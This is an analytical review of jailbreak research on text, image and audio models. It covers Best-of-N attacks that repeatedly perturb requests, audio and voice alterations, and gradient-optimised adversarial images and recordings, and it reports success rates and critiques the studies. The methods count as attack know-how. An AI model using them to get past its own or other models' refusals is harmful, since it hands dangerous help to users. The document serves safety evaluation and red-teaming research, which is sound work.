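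Some audio changes may also affect the model less than they affect a listener. When Hughes and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini to compare altered clips, both detected changes in speed but often described clips with different volume or reverberation as identical. GPT-4o also misidentified background noise and music, possibly because OpenAI's system detects speech and restricts other sound. A model's description of a clip is weak evidence of what influences its replies, but such filtering would remove some of the random variation before it reached the model.

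### Twenty attempts on ten open audio models

The later study most similar to the speech experiment is *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, May 2026), which tested ten open-source models. The researchers converted 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another public test set, into synthetic speech and allowed up to 20 attempts at each. They are a different group from the one that proposed the Beta model.

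The experiments used two versions of Best-of-N. One varied the recording's tempo, pitch, noise, reverberation, audio compression and added silence. The other varied the speaker's language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speaking rate. A language model judged the replies. The table gives the average success rate over the ten models and, for comparison, includes two attacks that reword the request.

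| Input | Recordings per request | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 1 | 7.1% |
| Request hidden among harmless material | 1 | 16.5% |
| Best-of-N, altered recording | up to 20 | 22.3% |
| Request set in a fictional story | 1 | 37.6% |
| Best-of-N, altered speaker | up to 20 | 45.8% |

Part of the gain from Best-of-N comes from having 20 chances, which would help even if the recording never changed. To isolate the effect of the changes, Feng, Liang and colleagues would have had to resend the unchanged recording 20 times as well.

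The two versions of Best-of-N had the same number of attempts, which makes the comparison fairer. The version that altered the speaker worked about twice as well as the other, but it could also translate the request into another language, which changes the words and not just the voice.

The language of a spoken request can by itself greatly change how often an attack succeeds. *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (2025) covers five open audio models and six languages. Without any added effect, spoken requests had an average success rate of about 2% in English and 12% in German. Weaker safety training outside English may therefore explain some of the advantage of altering the speaker.

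Feng, Liang and colleagues did not test commercial models or live speech-to-speech systems, and they caution that synthetic speech may not represent ordinary recordings. They used 20 attempts, compared with 7,200 in the 2024 experiment. Their 45.8% is lower than DiVA's 87%, but the two figures come from tests with different models, requests, perturbations and numbers of attempts, so the difference does not show that audio models have become safer.

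### Disagreement over single audio changes

Other studies from 2025 and 2026 changed the audio in one way at a time, and their results differ on how much this matters. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025) reports results consistent with the 2024 sweeps for GPT-4o's audio version. Edits to tone, intonation, accent, speed and background noise raised the attack success rate by less than 1.7%, and other edits did not raise it. The test used only part of the benchmark because of the cost.

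Open models varied much more. Qwen2-Audio was highly robust to the edits, MiniCPM-o 2.6 was moderately robust, and SALMONN was vulnerable. In all three, the audio encoder's outputs clustered mainly by type of edit rather than by what the speaker said. The edits were as distinct in the robust model's encoder outputs as in the vulnerable model's, which suggests that the difference in safety arises later in the network.

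The results differ most for reverberation. Hughes and colleagues found that it hardly mattered, whereas *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* reported that a single reverberation effect raised the average success rate from about 6% to 34%. In English the rise was smaller, from 2% to 18%. The choice of models does not fully explain the difference, because both studies tested DiVA, whose success rate in English rose from 1% to 15% in the second study. The studies also used different reverberation effects and tests, and any of these differences could be responsible. The 2024 result therefore holds for the effects that Hughes and colleagues tried, but not necessarily for every effect of the same kind.

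*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested changes in tone of voice. Requests spoken with a chosen emotional delivery succeeded against GPT-4o in 15 of 95 cases (16%), while control recordings of the same words succeeded in 1.5% to 2.1%. With 95 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 10% and 24%, but even 10% is well above the control rates.

The same study includes a small check with human voices, in which three people each recorded 20 requests. The recordings succeeded 25 times out of 60 when the speakers were coached to sound panicked and 19 times out of 60 when they sounded commanding. The 60 recordings share speakers and wording, so they provide less evidence than 60 separate requests would. Playing recordings aloud instead of sending the files directly still produced harmful replies, but less often.

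Some researchers search for effective changes instead of choosing them at random. *Audio Jailbreak* (2025) describes a benchmark that combines seven kinds of audio change and uses Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new trial based on earlier results, to find effective combinations that preserve the meaning of the request. Because this attack is adaptive, its success rate isn't directly comparable with that of random draws.

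### Single attempts on models from 2025

Most tests of newer commercial models do not repeat requests. In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 1,900 prompts. They sent requests as plain text, pictures and speech, but did not repeat them with new random changes. They used GPT-4.1 as the judge. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products.

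The image attacks used three published methods that move all or part of a request's wording from text into a picture. Two versions of Meta's Llama 4 were the most vulnerable, with success rates of up to 89% on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and up to 41% on other harmful requests, while plain text rarely worked. Success rates for GLM-4.5V, an open Chinese model, and GPT-4o peaked at 17% to 24% on the weapons requests. Like the pictures in the Best-of-N experiment, these show the request as text, but the methods are designed rather than random.

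For speech, Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the audio version of GPT-4o, with about 100 weapons requests for each type of change. Requests in unaltered synthetic speech succeeded 19% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25% with GPT-4o. With an added echo, the rate was 74% with GPT-4o and 75% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The rise from 25% to 74% is far too large to be chance, and it seems to conflict with the results from *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, mainly on the weapons requests. On general harmful requests, Kumar and colleagues found that most audio changes succeeded less than 10% of the time, which is much closer to the other studies. For the weapons requests, models may refuse technical questions less consistently when the questions are spoken, or the judge may have counted harmless technical answers as successes. A human review of the flagged replies would help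 decide between these explanations.

The paper's broader conclusions need more caution. Kumar and colleagues write that their best methods exceed 70% on weapons requests "across all models", but their image results for GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V are below 25%. They also describe Llama 4 as robust to audio and Gemini as fairly resistant to images, but their list of tested models doesn't include Llama 4 for audio or Gemini for vision.

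*AHELM* (2025), a broad benchmark of audio-language models, includes a fixed set of spoken jailbreaks that earlier researchers had used against GPT-4o. The December 2024 version of GPT-4o's audio model refused 99.4% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 53.3%, Qwen2.5-Omni 51.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.9%. A reply that is not a refusal may still be harmless, so subtracting these figures from 100% does not give the attack success rates. *AHELM* also raises the possibility that OpenAI patched this weakness after the original attack became public. If so, the 99.4% refusal rate is weak evidence of how the model would handle thousands of new variations.

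None of these later studies repeats the 2024 speech experiment on a newer commercial model or speech-to-speech service, so they offer no newer figure to compare with the 71% for GPT-4o Realtime. None of them tests Best-of-N with images either, and it is unclear whether anyone has done so on a vision-language model from 2025 or 2026.

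## Experiments that separate output randomness from input variation

Each attempt in a Best-of-N attack changes the input and samples a new reply, so we can't tell from the success rate alone how much each contributes. Hughes and colleagues therefore tested the attack with one source of randomness removed. In some tests they sent each request repeatedly without perturbing it, and in others they perturbed it but set the temperature to 0. They also took inputs that had succeeded once and sent them again.

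### Resending an unchanged request

To remove the input variation, they sent each of the 159 HarmBench requests 500 times at temperature 1 without perturbation. The image version was white text on a plain black background. For every model and input type, repeating the same input worked much less well than sending 500 perturbed versions.

The paper gives conflicting success rates for text attacks after 500 perturbed attempts. The rates are 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main text, but 66% for GPT-4o and 57% for Sonnet in the cost table. The researchers probably swapped the two names. The reported success rate with perturbations is 22 times the rate for plain resends for one of these two models, and 3.5 times for the other and for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table's rates for plain resends are calculated from these multiples and are based on the assumption that 22 is the multiple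 for Sonnet.

| Model | 500 plain resends | 50 perturbed versions | 500 perturbed versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 7% | 8% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | about 19% | 42% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 3% | 34% | 57% |

So fifty perturbed versions of a text request did at least as well as 500 plain resends. If the factor of 22 applies to GPT-4o instead, the rates for plain resends become about 3% for GPT-4o and 16% for Sonnet, and the conclusion is the same.

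For speech, perturbation raised the success rate after 500 attempts by a factor of 3 on GPT-4o and 4.75 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. For images, Sonnet gave no harmful replies in 79,500 attempts with unperturbed pictures, so the average chance of success per attempt was very likely below 0.004%. The paper compares this zero with the mistaken figure of 56% discussed earlier. The attack actually reached 31.6% on Sonnet after 6,000 attempts, so perturbation did help, but by less than the paper's comparison suggests.

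At temperature 0, resending plain text requests 500 times hardly raised the success rate on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. Such small gains are expected if only rounding error varies the replies.

Resending an unchanged request can work much better on a weaker model. Nguyen and colleagues tested 50 text requests on Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. With one reply per request, their model-based judge found no successes. With 100 replies per request at temperature 0.8, it counted half of the requests as broken. A simple check for refusal phrases counted all 50 as broken, but some of the replies it accepted were incoherent or unrelated to the request. The judge's 50% could also be too high. If it scores all 100 replies and wrongly flags 0.7% of harmless ones, those errors alone would make about half of the requests look broken.

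Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often refusals change when only the random seed changes. He sent 876 harmful text requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1, the label changed between seeds for 13% to 24% of requests, depending on the model. At temperature 0, it still changed for 5% to 12%.

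Some of the changes at temperature 0 came from the judge, a language model that sampled its answers. For one Qwen model, 154 requests each got five identical replies, but the judge gave mixed labels to the replies for nine of those requests. Feng and colleagues also point out that sampling the judge repeatedly can have the same effect as sampling the model repeatedly.

Larsen estimates that a typical vulnerable request needs only two attempts, but he includes only the 454 of 3,504 combinations of request and model in which the model fully complied at least once in 20 replies. This mostly excludes requests with a θ well below 5%. His set also contains copyright requests, which were by far the least stable and which Hughes and colleagues left out. The estimate is therefore of little use for predicting how a Best-of-N attack performs on hard requests that need thousands of attempts.

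### Perturbed requests at temperature 0

The opposite test keeps the perturbations but removes most of the randomness from the reply. Hughes and colleagues reran the full attack on text inputs at temperature 0, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. The success rate fell by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the other models in between.

These losses are easier to compare as numbers of attempts. At temperature 0, the attack success rate on Opus was about 91.8%, a level reached at temperature 1 after roughly 7,800 attempts. On Gemini 1.5 Pro it was about 22%, which had taken roughly 400 attempts at temperature 1. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore lowered the success rate about as much as removing a fifth of the attempts on Opus and about 96% of them on Gemini. The researchers call the overall difference surprisingly small, which is fair for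 Opus but not for Gemini, where more than half of the successes disappeared.

Temperature also made only a modest difference for images, but the loss was larger for speech. Hughes and colleagues suspect that the audio filtering mentioned earlier makes the attack more dependent on random replies, but they did not test this. The speech runs also stopped at 1,200 attempts, when success rates are usually still rising quickly, so the same proportional fall in θ would lower the success rate by more percentage points than it would after 10,000 attempts.

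The researchers think rounding error contributes little at temperature 0. The nearly flat results from resending the same input unchanged support this view for every text model except Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### How often a successful input works again

If a perturbed input succeeds because it reliably gets past the model's refusal training, it should succeed again when resubmitted. Hughes and colleagues resubmitted each successful text and image input 100 times. The table gives the average share of those replies that were harmful.

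| Model | Text, temperature 1 | Text, temperature 0 | Images, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% | 27.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% | 32.1% |
| Average | 28.6% | 32.8% | 24.6% |

The paper's caption gives the text averages as 32% at temperature 1 and 47% at temperature 0, which does not match these rows. Lowering the temperature raised average reliability by about 4 points, not the 15 the caption implies.

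The paper also describes image jailbreaks as generally less reliable than text jailbreaks, but this is true on average only because of GPT-4o and the two Claude models. On the other three, successful images were more reliable than successful texts.

At temperature 0, where the model always chooses the most likely token, most inputs succeeded nearly every time or failed nearly every time. An average success rate of 33% therefore means that about a third of the inputs that had succeeded earlier still produced a harmful reply. The other two-thirds had needed favorable random sampling as well as the right perturbation.

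For speech, the researchers sent each successful recording to Gemini 1.5 Flash another 200 times at temperature 1. The recordings worked again 15% of the time on average, but the median was about 2%. Half of them almost never worked again, while a few worked often and pulled up the average.

Even so, a reliability of 15% is high for this model. As estimated earlier, the average chance of success was about 1.2% per attempt. Since 71% of requests eventually broke, the average over those requests can't be more than about 1.7%. If every recording of a request had the same chance, reliability would equal that average. The measured 15% is about nine times higher, which is good evidence that some recordings are much more effective than others for the same request.

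### Small changes to a successful recording

Hughes and colleagues then tested how much they could change a recording before it stopped working. They again took recordings that had worked on Gemini 1.5 Flash, changed the original speech slightly, and reapplied the same perturbation.

Rerunning the software that alters a recording's speed produced a file that sounded identical but differed slightly in more than half of its sample values, because the software introduces a little randomness. This lowered the average reliability from 14.57% to 9.66%. Adding a spoken "please" and "thanks" lowered it to 2.45%, and speeding up the speech by 10% lowered it to roughly 1.5%, about a tenth of the original value.

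The original recordings were chosen because they had succeeded, so their chances of success were unusually high. Almost any change that affects the reply will bring the chance closer to the average, so these falls do not mean that politeness or faster speech makes a model safer. A recording that succeeds roughly 1.5% of the time is about as effective as a new random one. A 10% change in speed therefore removed nearly all of the original recordings' advantage, while the inaudible change left about two-thirds of it.

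The researchers infer that an attacker would have trouble improving a successful recording step by step, because small changes tend to make it worse. This applies to an attacker who makes the changes blindly, but the test did not cover one who knows which changes would help.

### The search for a pattern

Hughes and colleagues found no combination of audio changes that an attacker could reuse on many requests. None of 480 random combinations worked on more than 4% of requests for either Gemini model, and deliberate searches also failed to find a reusable one.

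The search that added one change at a time stopped improving after about 12 steps, even on its training requests. On other requests, most versions of this search ended with a lower success rate than unperturbed speech. The evolutionary algorithm made no steady progress, even on borderline requests that succeeded 40% to 60% of the time under repeated sampling, which should have been the easiest to improve.

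Changes of wording transferred much better between requests. The researchers also searched for a spoken introduction to play before each request, and the best one worked on 77% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model therefore had weaknesses that applied to many requests, but the searches through speed, pitch, volume and background sound did not find one.

The researchers also could not explain afterwards why particular recordings had worked. The settings of successful perturbations tended to cluster, but the clusters were unrelated to the topic of the request. When the researchers ran the recordings through the encoder of Whisper, a speech recognition system, the encoder's outputs for successes and failures did not separate at all. Statistical models trained on the audio settings also predicted success only somewhat better than chance.

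This does not rule out a pattern, because each attempt in that data had a single reply and most successful recordings fail when resent. Many of the "failures" may therefore have been promising recordings that failed by chance, and even a perfect measure of each recording's chance of success would appear to rank some of them wrongly. A fairer test would be to predict how reliably a recording succeeds over many resends.

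The difficulty of requests was much more consistent across models. The rank correlations reported earlier, typically 0.6 to 0.8 for text, probably understate how closely the models agree, because the number of attempts before the first success is a very noisy measure of difficulty. If θ is 0.01, for example, the first success can easily come after 5 attempts or after 300. This noise is why even two runs on the same model ranked the requests somewhat differently. The one exception to the agreement between models was a Llama model with the circuit-breaking defence, which correlated with the others at only 0.3 to 0.5.

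For speech, Hughes and colleagues used a steadier measure, the share of the 480 combinations that succeeded on each request. The correlation between the two Gemini models was 0.58 for human recordings and between 0.65 and 1.00 for five synthetic voices. A perfect correlation is hard to believe with data this noisy, and might mean that the attack succeeded on very few requests in that voice. Still, both the speech and text results suggest that the request largely determines how hard the attack will be, but which perturbation works seems close to unpredictable.

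### Small changes and refusals in newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found that irrelevant properties of an image can change refusals across many requests at once. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave the full request as text and attached an unrelated picture. Most of their tests used harmless requests on sensitive subjects, where a refusal is a mistake.

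On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, changing the picture from a white square to a black one raised the refusal rate by 22 percentage points. Of 100 requests, 22 went from being answered to being refused, and none went the other way. On the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, the refusal rate was 16 points higher with a large blank picture than with a small one. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate varied by no more than 8 points across all the pictures.

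Attaching a blank white picture to harmful requests cut the attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to zero, but raised it from 48% to 81% on Pixtral 12B, an open model. The commercial services tested give varying replies even at temperature 0, so Zhang and colleagues collected replies for both conditions in the same run and compared them request by request. The large differences are therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

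Newer models differ in how sensitive they are to small input changes. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test set for mistaken refusals and robustness in vision-language models, applied minor changes to images and text. Refusal rates changed by more than 25 points on GPT-4.1, but by less than 5 on average in the Gemini and GPT-5 families. Most of the changes raised refusal rates, typically by 5 to 12 points. A noisy background, for example, raised the rate on GPT-4.1 from 70% to 82%. An attacker therefore can't assume that altering an image will make a model refuse less often.

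Audio studies have found smaller shifts, again in different directions. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests audio-language models on harmless requests that sound harmful. Faster speech led to more refusals from Gemini 2.5 but fewer from MiMo-V2-Omni. Changing the voice from male to female while keeping the same words lowered Qwen3-Omni's refusal rate from 49.8% to 41.8%.

*Now You Hear Me* (2026) found that tone of voice alone made almost no difference to whether openly harmful requests succeeded. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 5% of the time as text and 6% as speech, whether the voice was plain or commanding. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, attacks spoken with emotion succeeded 16% of the time on GPT-4o, so the effect may depend on the tone and the requests.

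If a different voice makes some requests much more likely to succeed and others much less likely, the average success rate may barely change. An attacker who tries many voices on each request can still benefit.

### Why perturbations help

Hughes and colleagues suggest that perturbations work by increasing the entropy of the model's output, which means spreading probability more widely over the possible replies. If a model nearly always refuses a request in its original form, varying the input could make other replies more common, including harmful ones.

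Greater entropy alone is not enough for an attack to succeed, because the additional replies may be harmless or meaningless. Raising the temperature also increases entropy, but in Larsen's runs full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. He thinks the replies may have become less coherent. Hughes and colleagues likewise found that a temperature above 1 was less effective than a temperature of 1 in a speech test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and that very strong audio perturbations were less effective than moderate ones.

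In theory, perturbing a request afresh on each attempt works better than resending it unchanged only if the perturbed inputs have a higher average chance of success than the original. The resending experiments therefore show that, for many requests, the perturbations raised the average chance of success rather than only adding variety.

This could happen even if perturbations don't generally weaken the model's refusals. Suppose an unperturbed request succeeds 0.1% of the time, and each perturbation is equally likely to multiply or divide that rate by ten. The perturbed versions then succeed either 1% or 0.01% of the time, which averages to about 0.5%. That is five times the original rate, because the gains are much larger in absolute terms than the losses. The wide spread in reliability fits this explanation.

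Alternatively, the perturbations may make most versions of a request somewhat more likely to succeed, because the altered versions sound or look unlike the examples in the model's safety training. Hughes and colleagues propose something similar to explain why the settings of successful audio perturbations cluster. If so, resending a single altered recording many times should work better than resending the original.

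One test comes close to separating output randomness from input variation. It used the same audio settings for all 480 attempts instead of drawing new ones each time. The success rate still rose, but much more slowly than with varied settings, which suggests that variation helps beyond the effect of distortion alone. However, the fixed settings were mild. According to the paper's formula, they only added background sound and left speed, pitch and volume unchanged, so the test provides little evidence about stronger distortions.

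To separate output randomness from input variation, researchers would need to make many perturbed versions of each request and sample many replies to each one. They could then compare the results for a typical version with those for the original, and measure how much results vary between versions. Biroli did much of this for text requests in small open models, adding noise to the internal vectors. The image and speech experiments mostly retested inputs that had already succeeded, which doesn't show how a typical version would perform.

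## Experiments that compute the perturbation from the model's gradients

An attacker who has a copy of the model can use its gradient, instead of guessing, to change every pixel of an image or sample of a recording slightly in the direction that makes a harmful reply more likely. The attacker then recomputes the gradient and repeats.

### Why text resists this method

Tokens are discrete, so a small step along the gradient from one token's vector gives a vector that matches no token. Attacks on text therefore use the gradient only to suggest which tokens to swap, and must then test many candidates.

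In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) measured how much this held back the text attacks of the time. They used brute-force search to find texts that made GPT-2, an early language model, produce particular words, then tested whether two published attacks could also find such texts. The better attack succeeded in 11% of cases, and in 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Both attacks had also mostly failed against Vicuna, a safety-trained chat model, but because they missed most of the solutions known to exist for GPT-2, that failure was weak evidence that Vicuna was safe.

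In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) compared image and text attacks on MiniGPT-4, a vision-language model built on Vicuna. Their image took up 32 tokens in the model's context, so they gave the text attack 32 tokens too. The text attack used about 12 times as much computation and still worked less well. By their count, about 10^362,507 different images fit into those 32 positions, but only about 10^128 texts from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. They caution that better text methods might narrow the gap, and later text attacks have been much stronger.

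### What the attacker maximises

Let x be the original image or recording, δ the perturbation, and q the text that goes with it. In its most general form, the attack looks for the δ that maximises

E_r [ E_y [ h(y) ] ], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here r is a random transformation of the perturbed input, such as compression or resizing, and y is the model's sampled reply to r(x + δ) and q. The function h scores how harmful a reply is, from 0 to 1.

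The inner expectation is the average harm score over all the replies the model could give to one version of the input, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge's scores are all 0 or 1, this average is the probability of a harmful reply. The outer expectation averages the result over everything that might happen to the file before the model reads it. A gradient attack chooses δ to raise this overall average, whereas Best-of-N jailbreaking draws δ at random.

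The limit ε keeps the perturbation small, often by capping the change to any one pixel. Hiding the change matters when an attacker plants an image for an unsuspecting user to pass on to a model. Attackers who give the model the image themselves have no reason to hide the change, and several experiments drop the limit.

Most attacks on images simplify the objective by leaving out both expectations and making one fixed reply, or its opening, as likely as possible. The probability of a fixed text changes smoothly with the pixels, so the gradient is easy to compute. Because refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens, a reply that opens harmfully tends to continue that way, but not always. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Google's Gemma 1.1 that made the intended opening more than 60% likely,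 after which the model completed the reply harmlessly.

An attack can more directly target the average harm of the replies, the inner expectation. A sampled reply consists of discrete tokens, so its harm score jumps from one reply to the next and has no useful gradient, but the probability of each reply does. Geisler and colleagues use a standard result from reinforcement learning to estimate the gradient of the average harm from a few scored replies. In effect, the attack makes the more harmful replies more likely and the others less likely.

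The outer expectation is for inputs that must still work after being altered on the way to the model. Athalye and colleagues introduced this method for image classifiers in 2018 as "expectation over transformation". They averaged the gradient over many simulated viewpoints and lighting conditions, and 3D-printed a toy turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles. For a jailbreak, the transformations could be image compression and resizing, or the echo and background noise added when a recording is played in a room.

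### Images that work on the model they were made for

Carlini and colleagues attacked four versions of open vision-language models from 2023. Starting from random noise, they computed an image that made the model begin its reply with a given toxic phrase. The attack succeeded every time on all four models. The images for LLaVA needed the smallest changes. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others, although the average distortions it reports differ only by a factor of about three to five.

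Carlini and colleagues counted a reply as toxic if it contained the chosen words anywhere, so a 100% success rate is less alarming than it sounds. They also set the temperature to 0. They mention that for random output one could require the chance of a toxic reply to exceed some threshold, but they left this out for simplicity.

Qi and colleagues optimised a single image to make 66 derogatory sentences likely, and sampled replies only when they tested the finished image. They paired it with 40 harmful requests that had not been used to make it, drew ten replies to each at temperature 1, and checked them by hand. The table gives the share of harmful replies from MiniGPT-4. In the "small changes" column, no colour value changed by more than about 6% of its range.

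| Type of request | Ordinary picture | Image, small changes | Image, no limit | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on social groups | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The image worked far beyond the subjects of the 66 sentences, so it seems to have weakened the model's refusals in general. The optimised text, by contrast, made harmful replies about violence and crime less common. The model's safety training was weak to begin with, since the model gave harmful answers to half of the requests about violence and crime when the picture was harmless (first column).

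In *JaiLIP*, Mia and Amini (2025) replaced the fixed per-pixel cap with a penalty for differing from the original picture. Their method balances this penalty against the probability of the harmful target sentences. Under the attack, BLIP-2, another open model, continued provocative text with something toxic 69.2% of the time, up from 33.7%, and MiniGPT-4 did so 66.4% of the time, up from 28.0%. Their best attacks with a fixed cap reached 64.0% on BLIP-2 and 57.1% on MiniGPT-4.

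The advantage on MiniGPT-4 may depend on the setup, because Qi and colleagues had already reported 67.2% on a similar test with a fixed cap, though from a somewhat higher starting rate of 34.8%. Mia and Amini's own measurements do not support their claim that their images are imperceptible. On a standard similarity index where 1 means identical, the image scored 0.47, below the 0.60 of the attack with the tightest cap. In a second test, with 150 questions about transport, the share of replies that GPT-5 judged harmful rose from 30% to 75% on BLIP-2 and from 47% to 85% on MiniGPT-4. Mia and Amini did not test whether an image made for one model works on the other.

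### Most images fail on other models

Attackers cannot compute gradients for a commercial model whose weights are secret, but they could make the image using an open model and hope that it transfers. This often works for image classifiers, and researchers have also reported text strings that transferred from open language models to commercial ones.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open models. They computed images against 30 models, one model at a time, to elicit harmful answers to many different requests. Every image jailbroke the model it was made for in fewer than 500 gradient steps, whether or not the underlying language model had been safety-trained. None worked on any other model, even one with the same image encoder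 or the same language model.

They then computed single images against groups of eight models. This took about as many steps as attacking one model, and each image worked on all eight but on nothing outside the group. Only very close relatives of the attacked model were vulnerable:

- Three models started from identical components but had extra training data. A language model scored how harmful and useful the replies were, and the score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model.
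- Later versions of the attacked model became less vulnerable as training continued. After three passes through the training data instead of one, the score was about 40%, close to the 30% without an attack.
- An image computed against eight close relatives worked almost as well on a ninth, unless developers had trained the ninth in two stages instead of one.

The failures held across many models and three sets of training texts, so they are strong evidence about the usual method. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that serious efforts mostly failed to find transferable images, not that such images are impossible.

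Qi and colleagues had earlier reported some transfer between three models. An image made for MiniGPT-4 raised the rate of toxic text from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP, which also uses Vicuna, but only from 9.2% to 17.9% on a LLaVA model with a different language model. These figures are the best of four images for each pair of models, so they overstate how reliably the attack transferred. They also measure toxic text, which is easier to elicit than useful answers to harmful requests.

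*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes the failures to optimising an image to make the model produce an exact text. This creates a "spiky" optimisation problem, in which good images sit on narrow peaks. Another model's peaks are in slightly different places, so the image misses them. The paper's attack, UltraBreak, targets the meaning of a reply rather than its exact words and restricts which images it considers. The paper claims that this smooths out the peaks and greatly improves transfer.

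### Aiming at the encoder, in images and sound

An attacker can also target the vectors that the encoder passes to the language model, rather than the model's reply. In *Con Instruction*, Geng, Tran and colleagues (2025) computed images and recordings whose vectors resemble those of a written request. They look or sound like noise to a person, but the model may respond as if it had read the request. The attacker needs access to the encoder, the adapter and the table of token vectors, but not to the rest of the language model.

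The experiments covered five vision-language models and one audio-language model, Qwen-Audio. On 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, Qwen-Audio gave a harmful reply to 1.2% of the written requests and 61.4% of the optimised recordings. The rate for recordings rose to 76.2% when they were accompanied by a message that encouraged a detailed answer but contained no harmful request.

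The success rates are ASR@5 values, meaning that a request counts as broken if any of five sampled replies is harmful. The 61.4% therefore doesn't measure how reliably the recordings work. The average chance of a harmful reply would be about 12% if each successful recording worked once in five tries, and 61% if each worked every time.

The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA answered fewer of the written requests than the 7-billion version (2.7% compared with 15.6%) but more of the optimised images (74.2% compared with 27.5%). Geng and colleagues found that the larger model recognised the hidden instruction in 92% of cases and the smaller one in 43%, which partly explains why the larger model answered more of the images.

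They consider their method hard to apply to commercial models. In *Multi-Faceted Attack* (AAAI 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues report more success with an image that targets the encoder. They made it on LLaVA-1.6 and tried it on nine other models, some of them commercial, with an average success rate of 44.3%. They attribute this to the similarity of the encoders that different developers use.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the results of Schaeffer and colleagues, who found no transfer even between models with the same encoder. The target may explain the difference, because an image that imitates the meaning of an instruction depends less on how a particular language model reacts to unusual vectors. However, the image may not account for all of the 44.3%. MiniGPT-4, for example, gave harmful replies to 20% to 50% of requests with an ordinary picture, so isolating the image's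 effect would require subtracting the rate for the same requests without the optimised image.

### What sampling several replies adds

The two main studies that combine optimisation with sampled replies cover only text, and they use the samples differently. Geisler and colleagues sample replies during the attack to improve the input, but score the finished input on a single reply under greedy decoding, so any gain comes from a better input and not from extra attempts.

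On 200 HarmBench requests, their objective raised the success rate of an established gradient attack from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 57% to 88% on the smaller of two Gemma models. On a Llama 3 model with the circuit-breaking defence, it raised the rate from 2% to 23%. Adding one randomly sampled reply to the fixed target made no difference on Llama 3 8B. The rate rose to 56% when the attack also kept the most likely harmful reply it had found so far, and to 73% when it kept the model's current greedy reply as well.

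Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, instead left the attacks unchanged and sampled more replies to the resulting prompts. They tested five attacks on four small open models with 100 HarmBench requests. With the same amount of computation, sampling raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. It could also achieve the same harm with up to 100 times less computation, because one optimisation step took 35 to 392 times as much computation as sampling another reply. The table shows success rates for the gradient attack with a fixed target.

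| Model | 1 reply | 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after a harmful opening | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking | 2% | 11% |

A test with one reply per request would rank Gemma as safer than Llama 3.1, but a test with 50 would rank it as less safe. Much of the success also comes from sampling alone. Without any attack, sampling 50 replies per request succeeded on 46% of requests to Llama 3.1, more than the gradient attack achieved with one reply. But 1,000 replies without the attack reached only 65%, so the optimised text still adds something that sampling does not.

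Beyer and colleagues found that the optimisation mostly makes refusals rarer, without making the other replies more harmful. For most of the five attacks, later versions of the prompt were hardly better than the first, which suggests that part of some methods' reputation comes from repeated tries.

They also tried a target designed for sampling, which spreads the probability of the first token over as many options as possible. This tests Hughes and colleagues' idea that perturbations work by increasing the output's entropy. On Llama 3.1, the new target did worse than the fixed one with a single reply (29% against 37%) but better with 50 (84% against 79%). Raising the temperature did not have the same effect, because it also randomises the later tokens and the replies stop making sense.

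An attack that starts behind can overtake another as the number of tries grows. For example, one attack might have a 30% chance of success per try on every request, and another a 90% chance on half the requests and none on the rest. The second does better on the first try, with an average success rate of 45%, but after 50 tries the first has broken nearly every request and the second only half.

### Compared with random search

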